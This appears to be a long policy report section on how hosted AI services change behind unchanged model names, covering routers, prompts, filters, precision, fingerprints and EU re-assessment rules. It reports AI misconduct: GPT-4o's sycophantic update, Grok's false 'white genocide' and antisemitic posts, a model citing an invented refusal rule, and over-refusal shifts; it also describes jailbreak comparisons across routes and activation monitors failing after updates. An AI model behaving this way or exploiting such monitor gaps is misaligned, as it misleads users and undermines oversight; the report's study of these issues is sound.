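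Model identifiers contain very little information about routing. Bedrock is a small exception. Customers there reach some models through IDs such as global.anthropic.claude-fable-5-2, where the prefix shows how widely AWS may spread the requests but not which machine answered. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* explains the choice, as of October 2025, between global endpoints, which route dynamically to keep the service available, and regional ones, which keep data within a geographic area.

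Routing changes can greatly affect whether a safety claim holds. In autumn 2025, ChatGPT's router was sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to OpenAI's reasoning models. On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to handle such conversations better and began routing many of them to that model instead. A September test of how GPT-5 Thinking responds to a suicidal user would have been a good guide to how ChatGPT responded to such users that month, but a poor one by mid-October. OpenAI explained the switch in its release notes but did not give the routing rule a version.

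A router can also send requests to a model the user never chose. From March 2026, ChatGPT switched paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.4 mini, which wasn't in the model menu.

Settings can also change while their labels stay the same. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and restored it on February 4. An entry dated that day describes the changes and the fix. For 25 days, anyone who tested "GPT-5.2 Thinking, Extended" got less reasoning than they would have under the same label in the first week of January.

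API customers have traditionally controlled more of these settings themselves, but that is changing. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom values for temperature or top_p, the two usual controls on randomness in word choice. The integrator can still choose and record a level of reasoning effort, but OpenAI now chooses the other settings.

Serving software changes with little notice, if any. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had optimised the software that runs GPT-5.2 for API customers, making the model about 40% faster. It told customers the date of the change and assured them only that the weights were unchanged. It gave no version number for the old software or the new.

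Numerical precision is easy to describe because each format has a standard name, but Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven hosts, Together AI, states the precision at which it serves each model. They reasonably conclude that the other six could do the same and have chosen not to.

### Tools and the chat app

OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra lists ten tools, under names without version numbers, such as web_search and file_search. A tool can gain functions while its name stays the same. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's web search began to return images as well as text. A benefits assistant that searches the web would then receive a kind of input that no earlier test had covered. The agency's policy manual and the integrator's benefits calculator have whatever version numbers their owners give them, which in many offices means the date in a file name.

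The consumer chat app is the least precisely labelled product. OpenAI's release notes describe updates to "GPT-5.5 Instant" or "GPT-5.3 Instant" without identifying the snapshots before and after each update. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a snapshot of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring had detected more flagged content. Users saw the name o4-mini throughout. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models.

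Here is how the layers compare.

| Layer | Public identifier | Who sees it | What the provider promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model ID or snapshot name | Any API customer | Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for the life of an ID; OpenAI describes snapshots as consistent; Google's auto-updated aliases move |
| Provider's system prompt | No version number from OpenAI; Anthropic publishes text for its apps | The public, in part | Both companies update their prompts |
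| Integrator's system prompt | Whatever the integrator assigns | Integrator | Depends on the contract |
| Built-in filters | None in the model ID | Outsiders see announcements only | Anthropic may change them under the same ID |
| OpenAI's moderation model | A "latest" name and a dated one | Integrator | Continuous upgrades to the model behind the "latest" name |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Number for each saved set of settings | Integrator | A saved version keeps its settings; AWS may upgrade the detectors |
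| Azure content filter | None in the model name | Integrator, if it checks | On by default |
| Usage policy | None tied to a model version | Everyone | Applies to the whole service |
| Router | None, apart from a region prefix on Bedrock | Integrator sees the prefix | Anthropic may change it under the same ID |
| Numerical precision | Format name at Together AI | Together AI's customers | No general promise to keep it fixed |
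| Serving software | A fingerprint on OpenAI's older API | Integrator | Anthropic may change it under the same ID |
| Provider's tools | Plain names such as web_search | Integrator | OpenAI adds features under the same name |
| Agency's documents | Whatever the agency assigns | Agency and integrator | The agency decides |
| Consumer chat app | Family name | Every user | Regular updates |

### What developers disclose

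The most thorough survey of these practices is the Silent Updates Scorecard, which Abraham and Bucknall published in August 2026. It covers nine developers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts. It has 29 questions for developers, on topics such as version names, release notes, retirement and safety evaluations, and four separate questions for hosts.

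One author did all the scoring. The other checked whether each source justified its score and whether similar evidence had earned similar scores, but didn't rescore the developers, so the study has no measure of how often two raters would disagree. The evidence file has more than 270 entries, and when every developer scored zero on a question, the authors looked for a counterexample. They consulted many of their sources in May 2026, before OpenAI released the GPT-6 models.

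OpenAI earned the most points, 23 out of 37, and Meta the fewest, with 8. The averages are less informative than the individual answers.

| What the authors looked for | Developers that had it |
|---|---|
| A version or date in API model names | 9 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias leads to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a pinned snapshot | 1 of 9, and only in part |
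| A way to match an API response to the evaluation of that system | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the consumer chat app | 0 of 7 |

All nine developers put something like a version in their model names, but four of them don't document a snapshot that a customer can pin. A buyer could easily assume from the version number that the model will stay the same, which these four developers haven't promised.

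Lists of aliases are scarce, and a current list doesn't show when an alias moved from one snapshot to another. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant posted code that matched aliases to snapshots. The person who had asked replied that they wanted to know when an alias had moved, and was told that OpenAI had made some of these changes in "sneaky stealth". A forum post is weak evidence of whether OpenAI announced the changes, but anyone trying to work out which model produced last spring's test results would need their dates.

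Seven of the nine developers publish quantitative safety figures, and six compare one version with another, but they often omit a label identifying the version tested. For example, the forty-page system card for GPT-5 reports scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while API customers could call a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't identify which snapshot produced which scores, which would have taken only one extra line, so an auditor can't match the scores to a snapshot.

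Anthropic comes closest to tying its evaluation results to the model it sells. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company says it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, which has a fixed ID. Abraham and Bucknall count this as a partial success because some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest result is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it means that not all of those figures describe the model on sale.

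The zero for matching a response to an evaluation partly reflects how demanding the test is. To pass, a developer would have to let outsiders verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind an answer were the ones in the report. Currently, an API response includes a model name, which the customer has to take on trust. A developer could do everything else well and still fail this test, so the zero is less damning than the poor result on naming the snapshot.

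Customers have been able to call deepseek-chat through DeepSeek's API since May 2024, but the model behind that name changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months, or about one every two months. DeepSeek recorded the releases publicly and kept the name so that existing software would go on working. A safety report on "deepseek-chat" is therefore of little use to a buyer without a date, and even a dated report may not stay current for long.

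Eight of the nine developers publish release notes, but only two explicitly flag changes that affect safety. Of the seven with a consumer chat app, only Mistral includes the app's model updates in its release notes for developers. A policy official who notices something odd in a chat app usually couldn't tell whether the agency's API service had changed too.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a separate audit for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reached a similar conclusion. It reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers, seven developers and six hosts, and found none with a full chain of custody. Its standard required a versioned system in the evaluation and a version that customers can see through the API. Unlike the other survey, it also required a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation or narrows an earlier safety claim.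 The paper also reports four small experiments on how behaviour varies between settings and over time. The two surveys shouldn't count as fully independent confirmation, since there are only so many large providers and both teams read public documents.

### The same model from different hosts

A buyer who changes hosts may not recognise the model's name. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 on Anthropic's API and anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0 on Bedrock. Google Cloud puts an @ before the date. AWS also sells a second service, Claude Platform on AWS, which uses Anthropic's spelling, according to AWS's *Available models*. An evaluation that names "Sonnet 4.5 on AWS" could therefore refer to either service.

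The weights should be the same whichever host sells the model. Anthropic stated in October 2025 that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform. That statement covers the model, but each host adds its own layers around it. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of Azure OpenAI, whose default content filter is absent from OpenAI's own API. If an agency reads a test of GPT-5 on OpenAI's API and then buys the model through Azure, it gets a filter that was not part of the test. The filter may well make the assistant safer, but it might also block a resident who mentions domestic violence while explaining why they moved.

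Hosts of the same model can also differ in the numerical precision they use. Together AI serves OpenAI's public-weight model gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a format that uses about four bits per number. Groq serves the same weights without saying what precision it uses, so someone comparing test results from the two hosts couldn't rule out rounding as the cause of a difference.

Hosts also retire models on their own schedules. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, while Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days later. Cohere withdrew command-r-03-2024 in September 2025, and Bedrock kept serving it for about eleven more months. In the terms Ristea and Mavroudis use, the developer's name for the model no longer worked during those periods, while the host's name still did. A researcher could not have repeated an old test on the developer's API, even though customers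 elsewhere were still relying on the model.

For some of Meta's Llama models, Groq instead automatically sends requests for an old name to a newer version, according to its release notes. This keeps the customer's software running, which may be what the customer wants, but an error message would alert the agency that the tested model was gone.

The Scorecard's totals don't separate the hosts well, since six of the seven scored three out of four and Fireworks AI scored two. A buyer would learn more by asking each host about filters, precision and retirement dates than by comparing those scores. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its content, which is much closer to how packaged software works.

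### OpenAI's fingerprint field

Each answer from OpenAI's older API includes a field called system_fingerprint, which in principle is the label a buyer would want. OpenAI has described it as identifying the backend configuration that handled the request, and has advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether it works as one. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names in batches of 100 requests. They used one US account, set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable. Only the time varied, so any change in the field had to come from OpenAI. They collected 69,600 values, or 11,600 for each name.

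| Model name | Type | Distinct values | Share of the commonest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

A snapshot with a single serving set-up would have returned one value. The steadiest snapshot here returned 37.

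To see what this does to a monitoring system, suppose an integrator records one value, records another some time later, and raises an alarm if they differ. If value *i* accounts for a share *pᵢ* of responses, and the two responses are independent, the chance that they match is

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ² ≤ p_max

where p_max is the share of the commonest value. (Each term is a share multiplied by itself, so it can't exceed that share multiplied by the largest one, and the shares add up to 1.) Even for the steadiest snapshot, the two values would match at most 18.8% of the time, and the alarm would go off in at least 81% of comparisons. For gpt-4.1 it would be nearly 93%. Two requests a few minutes apart may match more often than this, because fewer set-ups are probably in use at any one moment, but nobody could run a benefits office on an alarm like that.

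Most of those alarms needn't reflect any change in behaviour. A large service can run the same weights on several kinds of hardware and several software releases at once, and consecutive requests may go to different ones. If the field records such differences, its value changes whenever a request goes to a different group of machines. Small rounding differences might occasionally alter a word without making the model any more likely to help with malware. Ristea and Mavroudis counted the values but didn't compare the answers that came with them.

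A count of fingerprints can't show whether the differences between configurations were material. The study's narrower conclusion, that the fingerprint field isn't a stable reference for an evaluation, is well supported. An unchanged fingerprint wouldn't prove that the configuration had stayed the same, because OpenAI hasn't publicly documented exactly what the field covers, and a new filter might not change it.

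The field still carried some information about which model had answered, mixed in with a great deal about the infrastructure. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 values with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, 94% of all those observed for that snapshot. This fits the fact that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the alias pointed to that snapshot at the time. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no values with any other name.

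The fingerprint field won't help many new buyers. OpenAI has deprecated it and left it out of the newer Responses API, the only API through which GPT-6 Astra can call tools. An integrator that builds a benefits assistant on Astra, with a calculator and a connection to the case-management system, won't receive a fingerprint.

The Scorecard, the ICML audit and the fingerprint study all observe providers from outside, so they can measure what providers disclose but not what records providers keep. Abraham and Bucknall caution that a low score isn't evidence of misconduct. A developer may have a precise internal log of every prompt, filter and server it has used. In February, for instance, OpenAI was able to report that it had shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on January 10 and identify which settings it had changed by mistake. The version numbers that the agency can't find may well exist, in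 which case a contract could require the developer to supply them.

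## How behaviour changes while the model name stays the same

How much missing version numbers matter depends on how much the unversioned layers, such as prompts, filters and routing, affect safety. Researchers study this by testing live services from outside or by changing one layer at a time in a model they control. Outside tests cover the products people use but seldom reveal why an answer changed. Controlled experiments reveal the cause, but often in models far smaller than an agency would buy. Companies' accounts of their own failures provide some of the missing evidence, because a company can look up what it changed and when.

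Outside testing goes back at least to 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT and found large differences on some tasks.

### Tests of live services

Besides auditing documentation, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports four small probes of live systems. One examines answers that redirect a user to something safer without refusing. If a resident asks the benefits assistant how many tablets would be dangerous and gets a helpline number, an evaluator who counts refusals would record an ordinary answer, and would also miss a later switch from refusing to redirecting. The other probes compare DeepSeek V3 across endpoints (the addresses at which hosts serve it), compare languages within one deployment, and repeat fixed prompts for 30 days with deterministic settings. Behaviour varied in all these respects. The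 paper offers the probes as illustrations and concludes that outsiders can't cleanly trace the variation to a mechanism.

The language result is a good reason not to rely on an English test for Spanish-speaking residents, but it would hold even if nobody ever changed the system. The differences between endpoints and between dates are more direct evidence of whether a model name identifies one system.

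*Forty Questions* (2026) covered 104 endpoints for 14 open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Hosts declared precisions from 16 bits down to 4, and some declared none. The highest price for a single model was up to thirty times the lowest. According to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), hosts with equally long model lists can still offer different variants and context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

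If a system prompt includes today's date, the model's input changes every day, even when the tester sends the same question and nobody edits anything. This makes variation over time hard to interpret. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) measured the effect of changing only the date. The researchers first reran 786 successful jailbreaks under the original date and got identical responses every time, so any later failure had to come from the new date. Under other plausible dates, some of the jailbreaks stopped working. Refusals of harmless requests hardly changed, and models without a reasoning mode still answered 97–100% of the safe prompts they had answered before. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of safe prompts rose substantially only under odd dates, such as one in 1941, going from 9% to between 24% and 31%.

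The researchers had picked the jailbreaks because they worked on one date, so some had probably barely worked. Similarly, if an agency keeps a list of attacks that succeeded in June and finds in July that a few have stopped working, it could wrongly conclude that the provider has made improvements.

In June 2026, an independent tester found a much larger difference after sending the same 100 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through Google's own API and through OpenRouter. The tester sent each pair of requests at the same time with the same system prompt. A panel of eleven AI graders judged that 57% of the answers through OpenRouter gave harmful help, against 12% of those through Google's API. The tester then fixed the route within OpenRouter, using each of two routes that OpenRouter labels as different Google services. Both reported the same dated version of the model,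 but one complied with 27% of the requests and the other with a few per cent.

The model also cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule in 30 of 291 refusals on one of the two OpenRouter routes, but in none of the 227 refusals on the other. The tester's system prompt contained no such rule. The model may have made it up, or it may have come from a hidden instruction somewhere along the route. An integrator who reads refusal logs to work out what rules a system follows could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

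Compliance under the dated version name also fell over twelve days, from 57% to 19%. With 100 requests, chance would typically move a rate of 57% by about 5 points (√(0.57 × 0.43 / 100) ≈ 0.05), so something else must have changed. But OpenRouter might have altered the requests before passing them on to Google, and the tester couldn't see whether it had. The system prompt also told the model to follow even harmful instructions, which no benefits agency would do. This was one person's test of one model, so it is some evidence of how big such gaps can get but almost none of how common they are.

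Chat apps and APIs can diverge in the same way. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models from four companies to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about migration. Every model gave sensible ratings to two control claims, one well established and one discredited. On the ethnonationalist claim, the web version of xAI's Grok 4 gave scores from 10 to 92 around the end of October 2025, with a mean of 33. By November 8–11, its scores had settled between 70 and 75. Scores from the API averaged about 25 both times, and xAI documented no change.

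Scarso and colleagues point to a post about updated system prompts that Musk shared on November 7, but they say they don't know the cause. In their figures, a faster model, Grok 4 Fast, scored exactly 70 in every API run later that month, so xAI might instead have begun sending web users to that model, which would look much the same from outside as a new prompt.

In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast still averaged 75 through the API. In the web app, 13 of 15 runs returned a bare 0 and the other two returned 40 and 42, which looks more like a malfunction than a different assessment of the science. The web figures come from small numbers of manual runs on one topic, but a gap of about 70 points under one model name is far outside the normal variation in the API scores.

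### Experiments that change one layer

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran one of the largest controlled tests of scaffolds, the software around a model. Six frontier models answered safety questions directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, producing 62,808 results. The scaffolds were ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting; a multi-agent version, in which other agents criticise the model's draft; and map-reduce, which splits a task into pieces, gives them to separate model calls and combines the results. Gringras fixed the analysis plan in advance and did not let the assessors know which set-up had produced each answer.

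ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold had little effect, lowering the share of safe answers by 0.7 and 0.6 percentage points respectively. The multi-agent result was within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set for calling two results equivalent. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points, or about one additional unsafe answer in every 14 questions.

Much of the map-reduce loss came from the test format. The scaffold dropped the answer options when it split up the multiple-choice questions, so the models had to reply in their own words. Passing the options along recovered 40% to 89% of the loss. Gringras then gave models identical questions in both formats and found that the format alone moved safety scores by 5 to 20 points, more than any scaffold did. For example, a model that scores 83% safe on a bias test with answer options may score 99% without them. Residents don't give a benefits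 assistant answer options, so a published multiple-choice score may be a poor guide to its behaviour even if nobody changes the system.

The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. On sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce cut Claude Opus's rate of good answers by 16.8 points and raised a Llama model's by 18.8. An integrator couldn't have predicted either result from the average across models. Gringras tested bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and needless refusals, which matter a good deal for a benefits office, but not whether the models would help with weapons or cyberattacks. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, and lists this as a limitation.

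Running a model with less computation can weaken its safety more than its ability. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studied small research models that run text through the same layers several times. An operator can save money by running fewer loops with the same weights. When Ouro-1.4B-Thinking ran two loops instead of four, its score on a set of school maths problems fell from 78% to 69%, while its rate of real help with harmful requests rose from 3.8% to 20.5%.

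An engineer who checked only accuracy on the maths problems might well have approved the setting that used less computing. The figures come from 120 maths problems and an unusual design, so a buyer can't use them to predict what would happen if a host cut the computing behind a commercial model. They are still a reason not to accept "accuracy is almost unchanged" as evidence about refusals.

### When the weights change and the filter stays the same

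A model update can stop a filter from working even if nobody changes the filter. Claude Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter, for example, starts with a probe that reads the model's activations. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of research from January 2026, describes such probes as a practical part of the safety systems around frontier models. A developer trains a probe on one set of weights. After an update, the model may represent the same request with different activations, which the old probe can misread. Filters that read only text, including most that an integrator could add to somebody else's model, avoid this problem.

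Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated the failure. They used small Qwen models to turn each of 10,000 online comments into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from those numbers, then altered the numbers without changing the classifier. Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. It fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

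Even so, the classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and in 72% of its errors it was more than 80% confident. Monitoring the confidence scores is easy, but it would have shown an operator little sign of trouble. Finding the failure would have required fresh examples with known answers.

The disturbance was probably much larger than it sounds. The paper describes it as about 2% of the embedding's length, or an angle of about 1 degree. But its formula for random noise adds a separate error, with a standard deviation of σ = 0.02, to each of the *d* = 896 numbers in an embedding of length 1. The errors together then have a length of about

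σ√d = 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

That is 60% of the embedding's length, enough to turn it by roughly 30 degrees. If the experiment followed the formula, the classifier failed after a large change to the embedding.

Artificial noise also differs from retraining because it pushes each comment in its own random direction, whereas a real update may move similar comments together and leave toxic and harmless ones just as far apart. Sahoo and colleagues warn that real updates may behave differently. Their experiment is good evidence that a classifier can fail while remaining confident, but it does not show how often a real update would cause this.

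In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Duan then applied up to twelve real updates to the models and tested the unchanged probes again. How well the probes still worked depended mostly on the kind of update.

| Update to the model | Cases where a probe lost 5 or more points of ROC-AUC | Cases where it fell below 70% |
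|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1–3% | None |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | 43–54% | 14% |

Performance dropped most for probes that detect personal information, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. A benefits agency would care about the personal-information probes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) later found a similar pattern in a 3-billion-parameter model, where standard probes lost about 8 to 10 points after fine-tuning and much less after quantization.

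Duan fixed the damage in all 111 cases that needed repair by fitting a correction, using unlabelled text, that maps the new activations back onto the old ones. So the updated models still held the information, but not where the old probes read it. A developer that retests its probes after each update could catch this with fairly little effort. A buyer would see only a new model name, or not even that under a moving alias, and would have to ask whether anyone had retested the filter.

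### Incidents that began with a prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to users on X. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Grok began raising false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions. In a post dated May 16, xAI referred to the incident as having happened the day before, so the change can't have lasted much more than a day or two.

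Grok posts publicly on X, and users there noticed the change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reported that xAI promised a round-the-clock team to handle answers its automated systems miss, which suggests those systems had missed these answers. This was the second such case in three months. In February, an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved prompt edit after Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation.

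A buyer with a careful evaluation from April would have had no warning, because the model's name was the same and xAI did not yet publish its prompts. Even after xAI explained the change, outsiders couldn't tell how much of Grok's behaviour it had affected. When Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the May 14 edit was responsible. The company later said it was.

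xAI responded by putting Grok's prompts on GitHub, so by July 2025 a buyer could read them. That month's version told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Grok then posted antisemitic material and called itself "MechaHitler", again in full view of X users. xAI removed the instruction on Tuesday, July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

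A buyer who had read the new line might have worried about it, but could hardly have predicted the result. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. A buyer who compared only the published prompts would also have missed another change. Four days after the removal, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which had made Grok too likely to echo posts by X users, including extremist ones. xAI said the update had been active for 16 hours and was separate from the underlying model.

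These episodes support the argument in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) that a prompt is evidence of what a developer intends, and that regulators who certify the text alone risk certifying intentions. The paper still recommends that developers keep versions and change logs, since those help investigators establish who changed what.

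Prompt edits can also go wrong even when a developer tests them first. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to make Claude Code, its programming tool, less wordy by adding an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing, and it released the change on April 16. While looking into complaints users were already making for other reasons, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and found a 3% drop on one of them for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It removed the instruction on April 20.

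The edit affected coding quality, and nobody reported that it made Claude more dangerous. But Anthropic had the weights, the prompt and several weeks for testing, and its first tests still missed the effect. A buyer who tests with two hundred questions about income limits should expect to miss some effects too. Anthropic has since said it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

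### Incidents in settings and surrounding software

The complaints that led Anthropic to investigate had two other causes. One was that on March 4 it had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the medium setting made the model slightly less intelligent but greatly reduced waiting. Users objected to this trade-off, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

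Anthropic explained this change in a dialog inside the product. Users could choose a higher setting, though most kept the default. An organisation that had tested Claude Code in February could therefore have known in March that its results came from a different setting, if whoever saw the dialog told the people keeping the test results.

The other cause was a bug that nobody outside Anthropic could have known about. On March 26 the company released software meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had made earlier choices and seemed forgetful. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.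 They fixed it 15 days after the release, on April 10.

Both problems were present between March 26 and April 7, each affecting different users, and together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic says it had trouble at first distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. An outsider could reasonably, though wrongly, have suspected that Anthropic had swapped the model, since new weights could have produced the same symptoms.

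Two details limit what an API customer should conclude. Anthropic says none of the three changes affected the API, so our agency's assistant would have behaved as before. Claude Code also has version numbers, and Anthropic named the releases that contained the fixes, 2.1.101 and 2.1.116. A company that had logged its programmers' versions could later have worked out which sessions the bug might have affected. In this respect Claude Code is closer to packaged software than a purely hosted service is.

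### GPT-4o, where the weights changed

The model itself can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and ChatGPT continued to call it GPT-4o. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Users quickly noticed and posted examples, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Results from its standard tests and from a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy. A buyer with an earlier evaluation of GPT-4o in ChatGPT could not have told from the model's name that the evaluation no longer applied.

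OpenAI's quickest remedy was to edit the system prompt, but Neumann and colleagues point out that the model needed further adjustment afterwards. ChatGPT therefore ran new weights under a corrective prompt for a short time, and an evaluation of the old model or of the new weights alone would not have described that combination.

Dated names for each set of weights, like the ones API customers already get, would have shown users when the old results stopped applying, but not whether the new version was worse. A buyer can't find that out in advance by testing the old version more thoroughly, either. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper for ICML, argues from theory and experiments that tests of a model's visible responses can't reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after a future update.

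### Whether the missing versions matter

There is strong evidence that unversioned layers can change behaviour in ways that matter for safety. xAI traced Grok's conduct in May to a prompt, and the loop experiment produced a fivefold rise in harmful help with identical weights. The evidence is weaker for the filters and routers that handle dangerous requests to frontier models, because much of it comes from small open models and the most dramatic comparison of routes comes from a single tester.

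It is much less clear how often such changes do harm. The incidents are a biased sample, since people heard about them because they went badly and, in Grok's case, in public. Companies don't publish lists of the prompt edits that made no difference. Researchers who studied ordinary changes often found small effects or none they could detect, as with two of Gringras's three scaffolds, most of Duan's quantized models and the plausible dates in a system prompt. But a harmful edit can look harmless beforehand, as Anthropic's word limit did.

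The cause of a change is the hardest part to establish from outside. Suppose the agency repeats its own questions in December and finds that the assistant refuses 12% of them, up from 3% in June. A stricter filter, a reworded prompt, a different route or new weights could each explain the increase. Abraham and Bucknall say that with closed APIs they can't directly tell a change in the model from a change in its deployment. To separate the two, someone has to hold every layer but one fixed, and for most layers only the provider can do that.

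The agency can tell that something is wrong with its assistant without knowing the cause, but it needs to know the cause to decide which parts of the old evaluation to keep. The June findings about what the weights can do would still apply if only the prompt had changed, but they might not if the weights had changed.

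## Which changes should trigger notice or a new evaluation

A material change is one large enough to require notice or a new evaluation under a law or contract. Most changes to a hosted service fall between correcting a comma in the system prompt, which clearly shouldn't count, and replacing the weights, which clearly should. It helps to decide which changes count before one of them causes a problem.

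Re-testing after every edit is impractical. METR had 10 business days for its work on Claude Mythos 5.1. If the integrator edited its prompt weekly and each edit needed a test that long, a year's edits would take 520 business days of testing, about twice as many as a year contains. But if the system is never re-tested, by December the agency has only a June report on a configuration that no longer exists.

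Notice and re-evaluation can have different thresholds. A provider can write a notice in a few lines, while a serious evaluation takes scarce experts weeks, so a sensible rule would require notice of many changes and new tests after few. Buyers and providers can set these thresholds in their contracts, and the US General Services Administration has written its own definition of changes that require notice. The best-known legal definition, in the EU's AI Act, has a single threshold, and a change that crosses it triggers a new evaluation.

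### The EU's "substantial modification"

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. A European counterpart of our agency's assistant would probably be high-risk if it assessed whether a resident qualifies, but might not be if it only explained the rules. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, which is a documented check against the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

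According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a later change requires a new assessment when the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Under the wording in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, the new assessment is due even if the same customer keeps using the system. CERRE is a European think tank whose series had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

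A new prompt or filter could meet the definition, which isn't limited to changes in weights. In June 2026, the think tank CERRE recommended that official guidance cover revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, reconfigured filters and changes to safety thresholds. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines at the time.

The Act's wording leaves room for argument about small changes. Under its definition, a change has to affect compliance, but an explanatory passage on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to a change that "may affect the compliance" of the system, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Almost any looser filter may affect compliance, but someone would have to test it to find out whether it does. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals don't override its articles, so a provider could reasonably argue for the narrower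 reading.

One of CERRE's examples resembles a change to a filter threshold. A company buys a tool that ranks job applicants, and its personnel department lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. No code or training data has changed, but different people now get interviews, and the system's risks may have shifted. CERRE leaves open whether this is a substantial modification. The answer depends partly on what the vendor anticipated at the start, which gives vendors a reason to define the initial assessment broadly. This would be fine if the vendor had tested the tool at a range of cut-offs, but a broad description without tests would let the vendor avoid a new assessment while giving the buyer no information about how the tool performs at the new cut-off.

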